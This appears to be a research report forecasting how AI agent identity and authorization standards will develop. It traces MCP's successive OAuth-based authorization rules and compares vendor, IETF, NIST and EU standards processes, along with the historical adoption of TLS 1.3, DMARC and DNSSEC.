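Companies that want working agents now build to the rules that popular agents already follow. For connecting agents to tools, those rules are usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In the Lisbon example, the travel agent would be an MCP client, and the booking service would run an MCP server that lists the actions an agent can request. In *One Year of MCP* (November 2025), the project's maintainers wrote that MCP had become the "de-facto standard" in under twelve months. They are hardly neutral, but competitors of Anthropic, the AI company that created MCP, act as if the claim is true. Google Cloud and Microsoft both endorsed the latest version in the project's July 2026 release post.

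The Model Context Protocol (MCP) spreads mainly through the project's software development kits (SDKs), libraries that save developers from implementing the protocol themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put SDK downloads at more than 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Build systems often download the same library repeatedly, so downloads are a poor measure of the number of users. But a change to the main SDKs reaches everyone who updates them, and the project expected those SDKs to support the July 2026 version within ten weeks of locking its text.

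### Five versions of the authorization rules

MCP names each version after a date. The first version had no authorization scheme, but early users had less need for one. AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2* explains that users initially downloaded MCP servers and ran them on their own machines, where a server can read its credentials from local settings. The omission mattered more once companies put servers on the internet.

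| Version | Days since the last | Main change to authorization | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | – | None; no scheme | – |
| 26 March 2025 | 141 | Optional framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Remote servers had no common way to check callers |
| 18 June 2025 | 84 | Separate authorization server, found through protected resource metadata; each token tied to one MCP server | MCP servers appeared to need to issue their own tokens; a malicious server could obtain tokens |
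| 25 November 2025 | 160 | Client ID metadata documents preferred to dynamic registration | Few authorization servers accepted dynamic registration |
| 28 July 2026 | 245 | Clients check who issued a response; dynamic registration deprecated | Clients that use many servers could confuse them |

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists the authorization framework first among the major changes in the March 2025 version. In the framework's examples, the MCP server was also the authorization server. A company could connect an existing login system, but its MCP server then had to issue a second set of tokens and keep them in sync with the first.

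Eight days later, Aaron Parecki, who works on identity standards at Okta and co-wrote OAuth 2.1, objected that this was unnecessary (*Let's fix OAuth in MCP*, 2025). He pointed out that OAuth treats the authorization server and the resource server as separate roles, and blamed the confusion on MCP's text and diagrams. The June version adopted his changes. It required an MCP server to publish the address of its authorization server, which could be the company's existing one.

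The June version also required the client to name the server it wanted a token for. Auth0, which Okta owns, explains that this prevents malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. Without this requirement, if the travel agent connected to a fake discount site, the site might get a token that the real booking service would accept.

The next problem was how an agent gets the client identifier it needs to use a new service. MCP had recommended dynamic client registration, in which the authorization server issues one on the spot. AuthZed, which sells authorization software, cites an Obsidian Security test in which only 4% of 660 authorization endpoints supported this. The November version therefore made client ID metadata documents the preferred method, which lets an agent use a web address as its identifier.

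The July 2026 version deals with "mix-up" attacks. An agent may have requests open with several authorization servers at once, and a malicious server can trick it into handing over a code that an honest one issued. Before it uses a code, the agent must now check that the issuer named in the response matches the one it recorded. The protection is still incomplete because authorization servers can leave the issuer's name out. The maintainers say that a future version will require clients to reject responses that omit it.

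Most of these repairs came from existing OAuth documents. The IETF published the rule for tying a token to a named server in 2020 and the issuer check in 2022. Protected resource metadata became an RFC only in April 2025, and MCP required it two months later.

A new version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification doesn't change practice immediately. In January 2026, Stack Overflow described the June 2025 version as "more widely implemented" than the November one. Authorization also remained optional in the November version, so an MCP server can follow the specification without restricting access.

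### How MCP's pace compares with the IETF's

MCP's four intervals average 158 days and total 630. In the 2018 sample of RFCs, the median time for an RFC to go from working group adoption to publication was 975 days. MCP's maintainers introduced an authorization framework and revised it three times in about two-thirds of that time.

This comparison overstates MCP's speed. Its maintainers can replace a version after a few months, so a version is in some ways more like a revision of an Internet-Draft than an RFC. If a standard is finished only when its text stops changing, MCP's authorization rules are still unfinished after 20 months. The maintainers also started from RFCs that other people had spent years writing.

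The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is slowing down too. The last three intervals between specification releases were 84, 160 and 245 days, and the next will also be 245 days if the project meets its current target of 30 March 2027. The project's November 2026 roadmap moved that target from December 2026. The delay of about three months is small compared with OAuth 2.1's five years.

In November 2026 the Model Context Protocol project announced a fixed cycle, with releases on the last Tuesday of March and September. Proposals must be final two and a half months before a release, and any that aren't ready move to a later one. This makes the date of the next release fairly easy to forecast, but its contents are harder, because a proposal that misses the mid-January freeze will probably wait until 28 September 2027.

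### What MCP and the IETF need from each other

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has relied on unfinished IETF work since its first authorization rules. It has required OAuth 2.1 since March 2025, although OAuth 2.1 was still a draft a year later. In November 2025 it began recommending client ID metadata documents, citing version 00 of the OAuth group's draft, and its July 2026 rules still cited that version. The November citation shows that the OAuth group has had this draft for more than a year. If the IETF changes the text, MCP's maintainers will have to ask developers to update their software or let MCP diverge from the final standard.

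MCP gives the IETF users and test cases, and people who work on both add pressure. Parecki, who is also an author of the client ID metadata draft, described MCP as "reshaping OAuth" in an April 2026 talk to MCP developers, *Evolution, not Revolution* (Parecki, 2026). That August, MCP's lead maintainers set out new priorities for the protocol in *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). They said the project would work more closely with the OAuth and WIMSE groups so that the underlying standards provide what agents need.

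There is little sign yet that this pressure makes the IETF faster. Companies can build products on a draft, so another year's delay hurts them less. In this respect, OAuth 2.1 is more like CUBIC, which waited years for an RFC because the software already worked, than like a document that companies urgently need.

The six-month adjustment suggested for existing implementations is easier to justify for client ID metadata documents, because an agent and an authorization server from unrelated companies must interpret the same file the same way. Three months still seems more reasonable. MCP's users already have a version they can build to, and those who have built to it may resist improvements that would break their software.

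### A2A and the foundations

Google announced A2A in April 2025 for communication between agents. An A2A agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and which login methods it accepts. The calling agent obtains its credentials separately, such as through OAuth. Google left authentication to existing standards from the start and avoided some of MCP's early mistakes. But if a woman's travel agent sends a request to a hotel's agent, requiring an OAuth token in the agent card doesn't establish how the hotel's agent can tell that the request began with her and passed through her travel agent.

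Both protocols now belong to Linux Foundation bodies. Google donated A2A in June 2025. Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025 to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded under the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The MCP project presented the move as a guarantee of "vendor-neutral governance". But MCP's core maintainers kept control of technical decisions. An Amazon Web Services engineer joined them in April 2026. MCP therefore remains a vendor specification, although more vendors are now involved.

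The foundations have slightly reduced the number of rival protocols. The team behind IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged its work into A2A in August 2025. But new protocols keep appearing. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, describes Agentic Resource Discovery, which authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face launched in summer 2026, and notes that whoever controls service discovery can influence which services are found. A Forrester analyst told Branscombe that organisations with protocols were in a "land grab".

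### Agent identity products

Large cloud and identity companies are also establishing common practice through their products. Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID in May 2025, which puts agents in the same directory a company uses for its employees. AWS followed with AgentCore Identity, which stores an agent's credentials and obtains OAuth tokens for it. Google Cloud can give agents on its platform names in the SPIFFE format. These products work best inside one customer's organisation, where an administrator can decide which directory everyone trusts.

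The clearest case of competitors agreeing on one method is Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension based on the OAuth group's identity assertion grant (ID-JAG). *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced in June that the extension was stable. When an employee logs in, her employer's identity provider checks her role to determine which MCP servers her agent may use.

According to the Model Context Protocol project, when the extension became stable it worked with one identity provider (Okta), the clients Claude and Visual Studio Code, and servers from seven companies, including Atlassian and Figma. The IETF had not yet finished the grant.

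Like the grant, the extension depends on both applications trusting the same identity provider, as Atlassian explains, so it wouldn't help with the hotel in Lisbon.

### Four possible outcomes

A standards body may take over a popular vendor specification, as the IETF did with two Google protocols. SPDY made web pages load faster by sending many requests over one connection, and the IETF used it as the starting point for HTTP/2. QUIC replaced more of the underlying protocol stack, including the parts that start connections and recover lost data.

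| | SPDY to HTTP/2 | Google's QUIC to the IETF's |
|---|---|---|
| Google announces it | November 2009 | June 2013 |
| First working group draft | November 2012 | November 2016 |
| RFC | May 2015 | May 2021 |
| Months from group draft to RFC | 30 | 54 |
| Months from announcement to RFC | 66 | 95 |

Google was already running SPDY and its own version of QUIC in Chrome and on its servers, but neither was quick to standardize. HTTP/2, which was based on SPDY, took about as long as a typical IETF document, and QUIC took much longer. The IETF spent some of that time improving the protocols. It replaced SPDY's header compression, which attackers could exploit to recover secret cookies, and replaced Google's encryption handshake in QUIC with TLS 1.3. Google then moved to the IETF versions and removed SPDY from Chrome in 2016. A standards body's takeover of a protocol is much less useful if the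 original vendor keeps using its own version.

A second outcome is that an industry foundation keeps the specification. In 2015, the software company SmartBear donated Swagger, its format for describing programming interfaces, to a Linux Foundation project. The project renamed it OpenAPI and still publishes it. OpenAPI is widely used, although neither the IETF nor ISO has issued it as a standard.

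In a third outcome, the vendor specification becomes a profile, a document that selects options from formal standards and specifies how to use them together. One example is SMART on FHIR, which lets apps read health records. Its developers, at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital, used OAuth 2.0 for app permissions, and HL7, the standards body for health data, published the resulting rules in 2018. The IETF still controls OAuth, while the profile defines details such as how an app requests access to one patient's record.

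Finally, competing standards can both stay in use. RSS 2.0, a format for news feeds, appeared in 2002. The IETF published a rival standard, Atom, in December 2005, after long arguments about RSS. Atom was more carefully specified, but publishers kept using RSS, which is still the usual format for podcasts. Feed readers supported both. Supporting two standards would be harder for delegation, because a service that accepts two kinds of proof must implement two sets of security rules correctly.

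### Is vendor speed enough?

The best argument for leaving agent security to vendors is that they correct mistakes quickly. An MCP release incorporated Parecki's criticism 76 days after he made it, whereas an IETF draft waits about seven months on average just for a working group to adopt it. Vendors also learn from use. MCP's maintainers now require a matching test in the conformance suite before a proposal that changes the protocol can become final, while the IETF normally requires no implementation for a Proposed Standard. Slow review also did not prevent the problems in OAuth 2.0 that PKCE and DPoP later had to fix.

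This is persuasive for problems the IETF has already solved. Parecki could suggest a quick repair because OAuth already separated the two kinds of server, and the mix-up defence had been an RFC for four years when MCP adopted it. MCP's record is much weaker evidence of how fast its maintainers could design a new and secure way to pass authority through several companies.

Another objection to relying on vendors is that it gives a few companies most of the control. The core maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) decide which proposals to accept and which to review first. In March 2026, the project listed proposals for DPoP and workload identity among the topics they weren't actively organising work on, and it made both a priority only in August. A bank that wanted to make stolen tokens useless could contribute to the DPoP proposal, but it couldn't make the maintainers review it sooner.

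MCP and the IETF differ in who can block a text. At the IETF, a participant with a serious technical objection can delay a draft, and an area director can stop it until the authors respond. Outsiders have no comparable power over an MCP release, although MCP's defenders can point out that its working groups are open to everyone and that employees of the same large companies write many IETF drafts. AIMS, for example, has authors from AWS, OpenAI and Okta.

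Breaking changes are a better-documented problem. MCP's maintainers added batching, a way to send several requests together, in March 2025 and removed it 84 days later. In July 2026 they removed sessions and the opening handshake, which some developers had built their servers around. The maintainers acknowledged that the July release contained breaking changes but said they didn't intend such changes to be the norm.

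The Model Context Protocol project has since adopted a rule that at least twelve months must pass between deprecating a feature and removing it. Some of the pressure for removal comes from users, with large implementers calling indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt", according to the project's proposal for the rule. Dynamic client registration can't be removed before 28 July 2027, so the first regular release that could drop it is the one in September 2027. A year's notice is probably enough for a software company, but it may be too short for a hotel chain that replaces its booking system once a decade. The rule is still untested because no feature has reached the end of its notice period.

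The most serious gap is delegation across organisations. MCP forbids servers from accepting tokens issued for other services or passing on tokens they receive. In the Lisbon example, this stops the booking service from sending the woman's token to the hotel, which is sensible because the hotel could use it to act as her elsewhere. But MCP's core rules give the hotel no other way to see who authorised the request and what limits apply.

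In the November roadmap, the maintainers acknowledge that MCP authorization "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", while callers increasingly act for absent users or launch sub-agents that should get less authority than their parent. They plan to combine workload identity, ID-JAG and token exchange. The working group for this was still forming on 16 November, two months before the freeze for the March release, so September 2027 is more realistic than March for rules in the main specification. An extension could come sooner because extensions have their own schedules. Either way, the hotel would still need a reason to trust the travel agent's company, which the two companies would have to arrange themselves.

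### Identity and delegation will probably end differently

The evidence from 2026 suggests that agent identity will be handled through a profile of existing formal standards. MCP's rules describe their authorization mechanism as "a selected subset" of the features in established specifications. The Agentic AI Foundation says the July 2026 changes "do not introduce fundamentally new authorization concepts", and Parecki tells developers they can secure agents without "reinventing the wheel". The planned work on agent identity relies on IETF documents, and A2A also leaves login methods to existing standards. SMART on FHIR took roughly the same approach for health records.

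The foundations will probably keep the rest of MCP and A2A, as the Linux Foundation kept OpenAPI. In their slides for the July session on agent communication, the IETF chairs told participants that they could coordinate with the two projects but "cannot direct" them. The proposed group planned to study existing protocols for gaps, which falls well short of taking one over. A takeover like HTTP/2's would require the maintainers to offer their protocol and agree to follow the IETF's version, and they have shown no sign of wanting to.

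The most direct route to an agent communication RFC by the end of 2030 is for the IETF to adopt MCP or A2A, but it is unlikely to do so. If it adopted either in mid-2027, it would finish around the end of 2029 at SPDY's pace and the end of 2031 at QUIC's, so it would be quite likely to miss the deadline. A smaller new protocol, such as the context identifier proposed in July, has a better chance of meeting it.

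Delegation inside one organisation should follow the same path as identity, since companies already use ID-JAG through MCP. Across organisations, competing proposals will most likely persist for the next few years. The two AAuth proposals take different approaches, the OAuth group has dozens of other drafts to consider, and MCP's plans depend partly on what the IETF decides. Existing products mostly avoid the problem by requiring a shared identity provider. If the IETF eventually agrees on an OAuth extension, MCP and A2A will probably add it to their profiles.

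The large identity companies could upset this forecast by agreeing to accept each other's grants. A hotel that used Okta could then check an agent registered with Microsoft, and the companies' shared rules might become normal practice well before any RFC. Such an agreement would do little for small firms outside it, and it would not resolve the forecasting question on delegation, which requires an RFC. It would also give the companies less reason to finish an RFC.

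## Government programmes and legal deadlines

Governments have tried to speed up AI standards in different ways. The US programme for agents relies on staff time, consultations and a planned laboratory demonstration. The European Union wrote deadlines into its AI Act before the supporting standards existed, and then had to move those deadlines.

### NIST's first ten months

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three strands: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's own role is modest. It hosts technical meetings and analyses gaps in existing standards, according to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*. In its launch announcement, NIST (2026) asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on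 agent identity by 2 April, and promised listening sessions from April. Standards bodies responded, including the OpenID Foundation, which filed a submission on agent security in March, but none of these dates requires them to complete any work.

Another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), handles the work on identity. The NCCoE builds example systems with companies. In its concept paper, published on 5 February, Booth and colleagues proposed three settings for a demonstration: office work, security operations and software development. Besides MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, they are considering SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems. When an employee leaves, the employer could use SCIM to shut down all the accounts held by that employee's agent.

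The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). That was a lot for a small team to read. NIST began a series of blog posts in August and published the second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. Galluzzo was due to present the feedback and next steps at a conference on 10 November, and the advance description still listed the project as "planned".

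By 17 November the NCCoE had released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. But its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still describes a "potential" project and lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". More than seven months after the comment period closed, the centre was still asking whether a demonstration was the right output and had yet to publish the draft project description.

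The "SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a September executive order told agencies to use the term instead of "AI". A forecaster who searches NIST's site only for "AI agent" could therefore miss the final guide.

### How long a practice guide takes

If the project goes ahead, NCCoE engineers and participating companies will build a working example from commercially available products. They will then publish a practice guide that explains how they configured it and what they learned. Companies could choose whether to copy the design. The guide would not define a new protocol, and it will probably come out after the standards because the engineers need products they can buy.

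An NCCoE project normally starts with a draft description, which the centre revises after public comment. The centre then invites companies to take part, signs agreements with them, builds the example and publishes at least one draft guide before the final version. The table shows how long four finished projects took, counted from the month when the centre settled the description or invited companies to join.

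| Project | Start | Final guide | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on for emergency workers' mobile apps | November 2016 | August 2021 | 57 |
| Security of remote patient monitoring | May 2019 | February 2022 | 33 |
| Checking that new computers are genuine | March 2020 | December 2022 | 33 |
| Zero trust architecture | October 2020 | June 2025 | 56 |

The median is about 45 months. The sign-on project, which is the closest in subject because it also applied OAuth, was the slowest of the four. The sample leaves out projects that never produced a final guide, so a new project's true prospects are somewhat worse.

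If the NCCoE settles the agent project's description in mid-2027, a 33-month project would finish in early 2030 and a 45-month one in early 2031. To meet the forecasting deadline of 31 December 2028, the centre would have to finish in about 18 months, which it did not do in any of the four earlier projects. Laplace's rule of succession, which avoids treating an event as impossible just because it hasn't been observed, puts the chance of meeting the deadline at (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 17%.

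That figure may be too high, because the centre could choose another kind of output, which would not count. It may also be too low, because Booth and colleagues intend to publish in stages, and one final volume is enough to resolve the question yes. About 15% seems reasonable. A draft project description early in 2027 would justify raising it a little, and a published draft guide by the end of that year would justify raising it a lot.

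NIST can publish much faster when it has nothing to build. It held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026 and had published the report by 2 November, less than six months later, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report mainly records what participants thought. The forthcoming publications on agent identity could include several reports of this kind, which forecasters could mistake for the practice guide.

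### Control overlays for agents

A less prominent NIST project might end up with more force because it builds on SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to apply to their systems. In August 2025 NIST proposed five overlays for AI, each of which selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. The five include one for single agents and one for systems of several agents.

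The catalogue already contains controls for identifying services and for "least privilege", the principle that a program should get no more access than it needs. An overlay could specify what these mean for an agent, for example, that each agent needs its own identity and short-lived credentials. It could state the required result without choosing a protocol, so it would not have to wait for the IETF. That also limits its value as a standard, because two agencies could satisfy the same control with products that don't work together.

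NIST's first discussion draft, in January 2026, covered predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications, and left the agent overlays for later. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft report about attacks on agents, with comments due by 18 December. The report supplies shared terms for the attacks and their remedies but leaves agent identity to other projects, so forecasters should not count every NIST document about agents as progress on identity.

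### How guidance becomes binding

A commenter on NIST's August post, from the security company Atsign, wrote that people handle agent credentials badly because that is the fastest way to get something working, and that "You do not fix that with guidance." Atsign sells an alternative, but the point is fair, since guidance changes behaviour mostly when somebody with power over a company asks whether the company follows it.

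As a buyer, a government can write a guideline into its contracts. NIST's guidelines on access tokens are the best current example for agents, because Booth and colleagues plan to apply them in the demonstration. NIST (2026) published the final version on 15 September. The guidelines give agencies and cloud providers recommendations on issuing, checking and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

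As first issued, the January 2025 executive order that called for the guidelines also directed officials to add them, within 60 days of publication, to the requirements of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. Providers that wanted federal customers would then have to follow the guidelines, and they would probably use the same login system for their other customers. A later order amended the January one, so the event to look for is a change in FedRAMP's rules.

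Government contracts can take a long time to get a security standard adopted. NIST published SP 800-171, its guidelines for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' systems, in June 2015. The Defense Department required contractors to comply by the end of 2017, but for years it relied mainly on their own statements that they complied. It began to phase certification into new contracts only in November 2025, more than ten years after the guidelines were published.

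Bank supervisors can get security measures adopted faster because their examiners already visit the banks. In October 2005 the US banking agencies issued guidance that a password alone was inadequate for high-risk online transactions, and told banks that examiners would expect them to conform by the end of 2006, about 14 months later. But the guidance did not require a particular technology, and many banks met it with security questions and device checks that attackers later learned to defeat.

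To get a security certificate, a company must show an auditor that it controls access to its systems. If there is no accepted test for agents, the auditor may accept a shared API key as long as the company explains it in writing. Once NIST or another respected body publishes a test, the auditor can ask why the company doesn't meet it. Insurers and large customers often rely on these audits, so even firms that never sell to a government can face pressure to meet the test.

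All this depends on agencies deciding what to require. In August 2026 a senior intelligence official, Doug Cossa, said that the US government had no single system across agencies for identifying AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Until agencies agree on one, each may write different requirements into its contracts. Procurement would also do little for the handover in the Lisbon example. A travel company with federal customers might have to identify its own agents, but NIST's first phase leaves out the hotel's side of the trip.

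### The AI Act's standards

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act took effect, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, to produce standards supporting the Act by 30 April 2025. That deadline would have given companies 15 months to prepare before most rules for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, applied on 2 August 2026.

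The standards bodies missed the deadline by a wide margin. They had started from a draft law that was still changing. They also couldn't adopt the existing ISO standards unchanged, because those help an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the AI Act covers risks to other people's health, safety and rights. A joint committee of national experts had to agree on how to turn the Act's legal concepts into requirements that a company can test.

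In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. Small groups of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that won its public enquiry vote could go to publication without the usual second vote. The two bodies aimed to have the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026, about 20 months after the original deadline. The draft on quality management was the first to reach public enquiry, on 30 October 2025.

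In November 2025, before seeing whether the measures worked, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed new dates. The rules for uses such as hiring would move by 16 months to 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, would move by a year to 2 August 2028.

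The last quarter of 2026 ends this month. Even standards published by then will have no legal effect until the Commission has assessed and cited them.

The request covers risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment, but not agent identity. The standards on cybersecurity and record-keeping come closest. They could lead a company to restrict who can interfere with its AI system and to log what the system did, but the committee has no reason under the AI Act to design a credential that a hotel could check. In any case, booking holidays isn't on the law's list of high-risk uses.

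### Why ETSI was faster

ETSI, one of Europe's three official standards bodies, published the European Standard EN 304 223 in January 2026. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, grouped under 13 principles that cover the stages from design to disposal.

The ETSI standard began as a British government code of practice. The government consulted on a draft in May 2024 and published the code in January 2025. By April, ETSI had turned it into a technical specification, which its own committee could approve. ETSI then put a revised version to the national standards bodies as a full European Standard. The process took about 20 months from the British draft. The AI Act standards will have taken about 43 months from the Commission's request even if they all arrive this month.

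The comparison makes ETSI look faster than it was, because British officials had worked on the code before May 2024. That earlier work is also the main reason ETSI finished quickly, since its committee received an almost complete text that companies had already commented on. The subject was also narrower, and much of it was familiar security practice, such as keeping an inventory of systems and testing them before release. Little depended on the exact wording, because companies can adopt EN 304 223 voluntarily. The AI Act standards will carry a presumption of compliance, which gives every company affected a reason to argue over each requirement.

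EN 304 223 includes a rule that developers and operators give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. The rule is sensible for the travel agent, and an auditor could check compliance. The standard does not specify how the agent proves its identity or passes authority on, so it resolves none of the six forecasting questions. ETSI left such problems to others, which is partly why it produced the standard quickly.

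### What legal deadlines did to publication dates

The clearest case of a deadline that worked is the standard for federal identity cards. On 27 August 2004 President George W. Bush ordered a common card for federal employees and contractors, and gave the Commerce Department six months to issue the standard. NIST, part of that department, published it on 25 February 2005, two days early. NIST could decide the text on its own, and the Defense Department was already issuing smart cards to its staff. The speed had some drawbacks, as NIST had to publish a revised version about a year later, and agencies took years to issue the cards.

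The European Commission adopted security rules for wireless devices that would apply from August 2024, and asked CEN and CENELEC for standards. When the standards ran late, the Commission postponed the date by a year. The standards, known as EN 18031, came out in August 2024, and the Commission cited them in January 2025, six months before the new date. It also attached restrictions. For example, a device that lets its owner skip setting a password is not presumed to comply with the rules.

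| Case | Original legal date | When the document arrived | What happened to the legal date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal identity card | Standard due February 2005 | February 2005 | Kept |
| US token guidelines | Guidelines due October 2025 | September 2026 | Passed, 11 months before publication |
| EU wireless device security | Rules apply August 2024 | Published August 2024, cited January 2025 | Moved by 12 months |
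| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Rules apply August 2026 | Main standards due by the end of 2026 | Moved by 16 months under the May 2026 agreement |

A simple explanation fits these four cases, though they are too few to establish a rule. When one agency controls the text, an order can make finishing it a priority, although the agency may still be late, as happened with the token guidelines. A deadline doesn't remove disagreements when many companies and countries have to agree, and governments then find it easier to postpone the law than to punish companies for not following standards that don't exist.

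A legal deadline can speed up work on a standard even if the deadline is later postponed. EN 18031 might not exist without the European rules, and it was ready in time for the second deadline. If the Commission takes about five months to cite the AI Act standards, as it did with EN 18031, standards published this month would gain legal effect around May 2027. Companies would then have roughly half a year to prepare before the new December deadline, less than half the time in the original plan. Another delay to the standards would renew pressure to postpone the deadline again.

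None of these programmes justifies an earlier median date for the IETF drafts on agent identity. The AI Act contains no request for such a standard, and NIST plans to apply the IETF's work and send feedback but has no power to speed it up. European law also limits the presumption of compliance to standards produced by CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, so one of these bodies would have to adopt or refer to an RFC before it could have that effect.

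A contract rule that named a particular agent standard would give companies a reason to finish the text, perhaps enough to justify the six-month reduction suggested for specifications that several companies urgently need. But officials rarely require an unfinished standard, so the rule would most likely come after the RFC is published and affect how quickly companies adopt the standard.

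## How fast published security standards come into use

Once a standards body publishes a specification, companies still have to build it into their products and turn it on. TLS 1.3 was in use on half of Firefox's connections 26 months after publication. DNSSEC had not reached half of internet users after 19 years.

### Four adoption curves

TLS 1.3 encrypts web traffic. DMARC lets the owner of an email domain tell mail services how to handle messages that falsely use that domain. Passkeys replace passwords with cryptographic keys. They are based on FIDO2, which combines WebAuthn with a protocol for communicating with security devices. DNSSEC adds signatures to the domain name system, so a computer can check that the address it gets for a website is genuine.

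| Standard | What the share counts | Measured share | Time to 10% | Time to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 (August 2018) | Million most popular websites | 21% in May 2019, 31% in November 2019, 48% in December 2020 | Before publication | About 2½ years |
| TLS 1.3 | .com, .net and .org domains | 5.8% in May 2019, 9.3% in November 2019 | About 17 months | Unknown |
| TLS 1.3 | Firefox desktop connections | 50% in October 2020, 57% in November 2021 | Unknown | 26 months |
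| DMARC (March 2015) | Popular domains | 5% in January 2018, 27% in 2023, 48% in 2025 | 3 to 8 years | About 10 years or more |
| Passkeys (March 2019) | Sign-ins at a group of large companies | 26% in October 2025 | Under 7 years | Not reached by then |
| DNSSEC (March 2005) | Users whose network checks signatures | Just over 10% in 2014, about a third in 2024 | About 9 years | Not reached after 19 years |
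| DNSSEC | .com domains with signatures | About 1% in 2017, about 4% in 2024 | Not reached after 19 years | Not reached after 19 years |

The 2019 website figures come from *Tracking the deployment of TLS 1.3 on the Web* (Holz, Hiller and colleagues, 2020), which is based on scans of about 275 million domains. The 17 months is a short extrapolation from the last two scans. The Firefox figures come from *A Client-Side Seat to TLS Deployment* (Birghan and van der Merwe), which uses the browser's own usage data. That paper cites the 48% from another study.

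The choice of denominator can change the estimated adoption time by years. In late 2020, when TLS 1.3 carried half of Firefox's connections, the SANS Internet Storm Center found support on only slightly more than 20% of all HTTPS servers. People spend most of their time on a small number of sites, and those sites had upgraded first. The denominator matters even within a single scan. In May 2019, Holz, Amann and colleagues found the protocol on 18.5% of the popular domains that had an internet address, or 21% of those that accepted HTTPS connections (*The Era of TLS 1.3*, 2019).

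### Why TLS 1.3 spread quickly

Most website owners did nothing to get TLS 1.3. Browsers updated automatically, and hosting companies turned it on for their customers. Cloudflare, which sits between millions of websites and their visitors, made it the default for its cheaper plans in September 2016, almost two years before the RFC was published. In May 2019, Cloudflare served 13.5% of the popular domains that used any version of TLS, but 60% of those that used TLS 1.3. The website builder Squarespace did not support TLS 1.3 before February 2019, but by March nearly 90% of its domains used it.

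Customers of other hosts got TLS 1.3 later. In November 2019, Holz and colleagues found it on about 4% of popular domains hosted by Amazon, under 2% of those on Microsoft's Azure and almost none at GoDaddy. Government sites had the lowest share of any common category, and finance and education sites were also low. Holz and colleagues suggest that such organisations upgrade late because they have more compliance rules to satisfy. Banks may therefore be slow to adopt agent standards too.

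The previous version, TLS 1.2, had no such push. It came out in 2008 and didn't reach half of the connections in the same monitoring data until 2014. Browsers and the main encryption library were slow to support it, and adoption sped up only after researchers published attacks on the older versions.

The same split between central switches and individual decisions is visible today in post-quantum encryption, which protects traffic against future quantum computers. According to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*, Cloudflare has turned it on for every domain it serves, so a visitor needs only a recent browser. But Cloudflare's customers run the "origin" servers behind its network, and have to upgrade those themselves. TechnologyChecker's *HTTP Protocol Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) gives these shares from Cloudflare's data:

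| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from visitors that use post-quantum encryption | 32.0% | 57.3% |
| Scanned origin servers that support it | 4.9% | 11.9% |

NIST published the algorithm behind the new post-quantum encryption in August 2024. Within two years, half of visitors' requests used this encryption, but only just over 10% of the servers did.

Even when a standard spreads quickly at first, some sites take much longer to adopt it. TLS 1.3 handled about 94% of requests to Cloudflare in the third quarter of 2026, if the total includes QUIC, which has TLS 1.3 built in. An undated survey by the security company F5 found that 25% of the million most popular websites still didn't support it.

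### When each organisation has to act

A company that adopts DMARC has to find every service that sends email in its name, including payroll providers and marketing tools, and set each one up correctly. If it makes a mistake, its own messages may not be delivered. Much of the benefit goes to the people who would otherwise receive forged mail.

Hang Hu and Gang Wang found valid DMARC records on 5.1% of the million most popular domains in January 2018, almost three years after the RFC was published. The email security company EasyDMARC found DMARC records on 27.2% of 1.8 million popular email domains in 2023 and 47.7% in 2025. Between those two counts, in October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would need a DMARC record from February 2024. Google set the threshold at about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. The rule changed the incentives, because a business that ignored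 it risked being unable to reach its customers by email.

The share rose by about 4 percentage points a year before the rule and about 10 a year after it. The comparison is rough because the lists of domains differ, but the pace plausibly doubled. Google also reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail fell by 65% in 2024. The rule allows senders to publish a policy of "none", which means they ask mail services to take no action against forged messages. Many senders did only that, so the 47.7% overstates the share of domains with real protection.

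DMARC was an informational RFC throughout this period, and Google and Yahoo required it without waiting for the IETF to make it a standard. The same could happen with AIMS, the informational draft on agent architecture.

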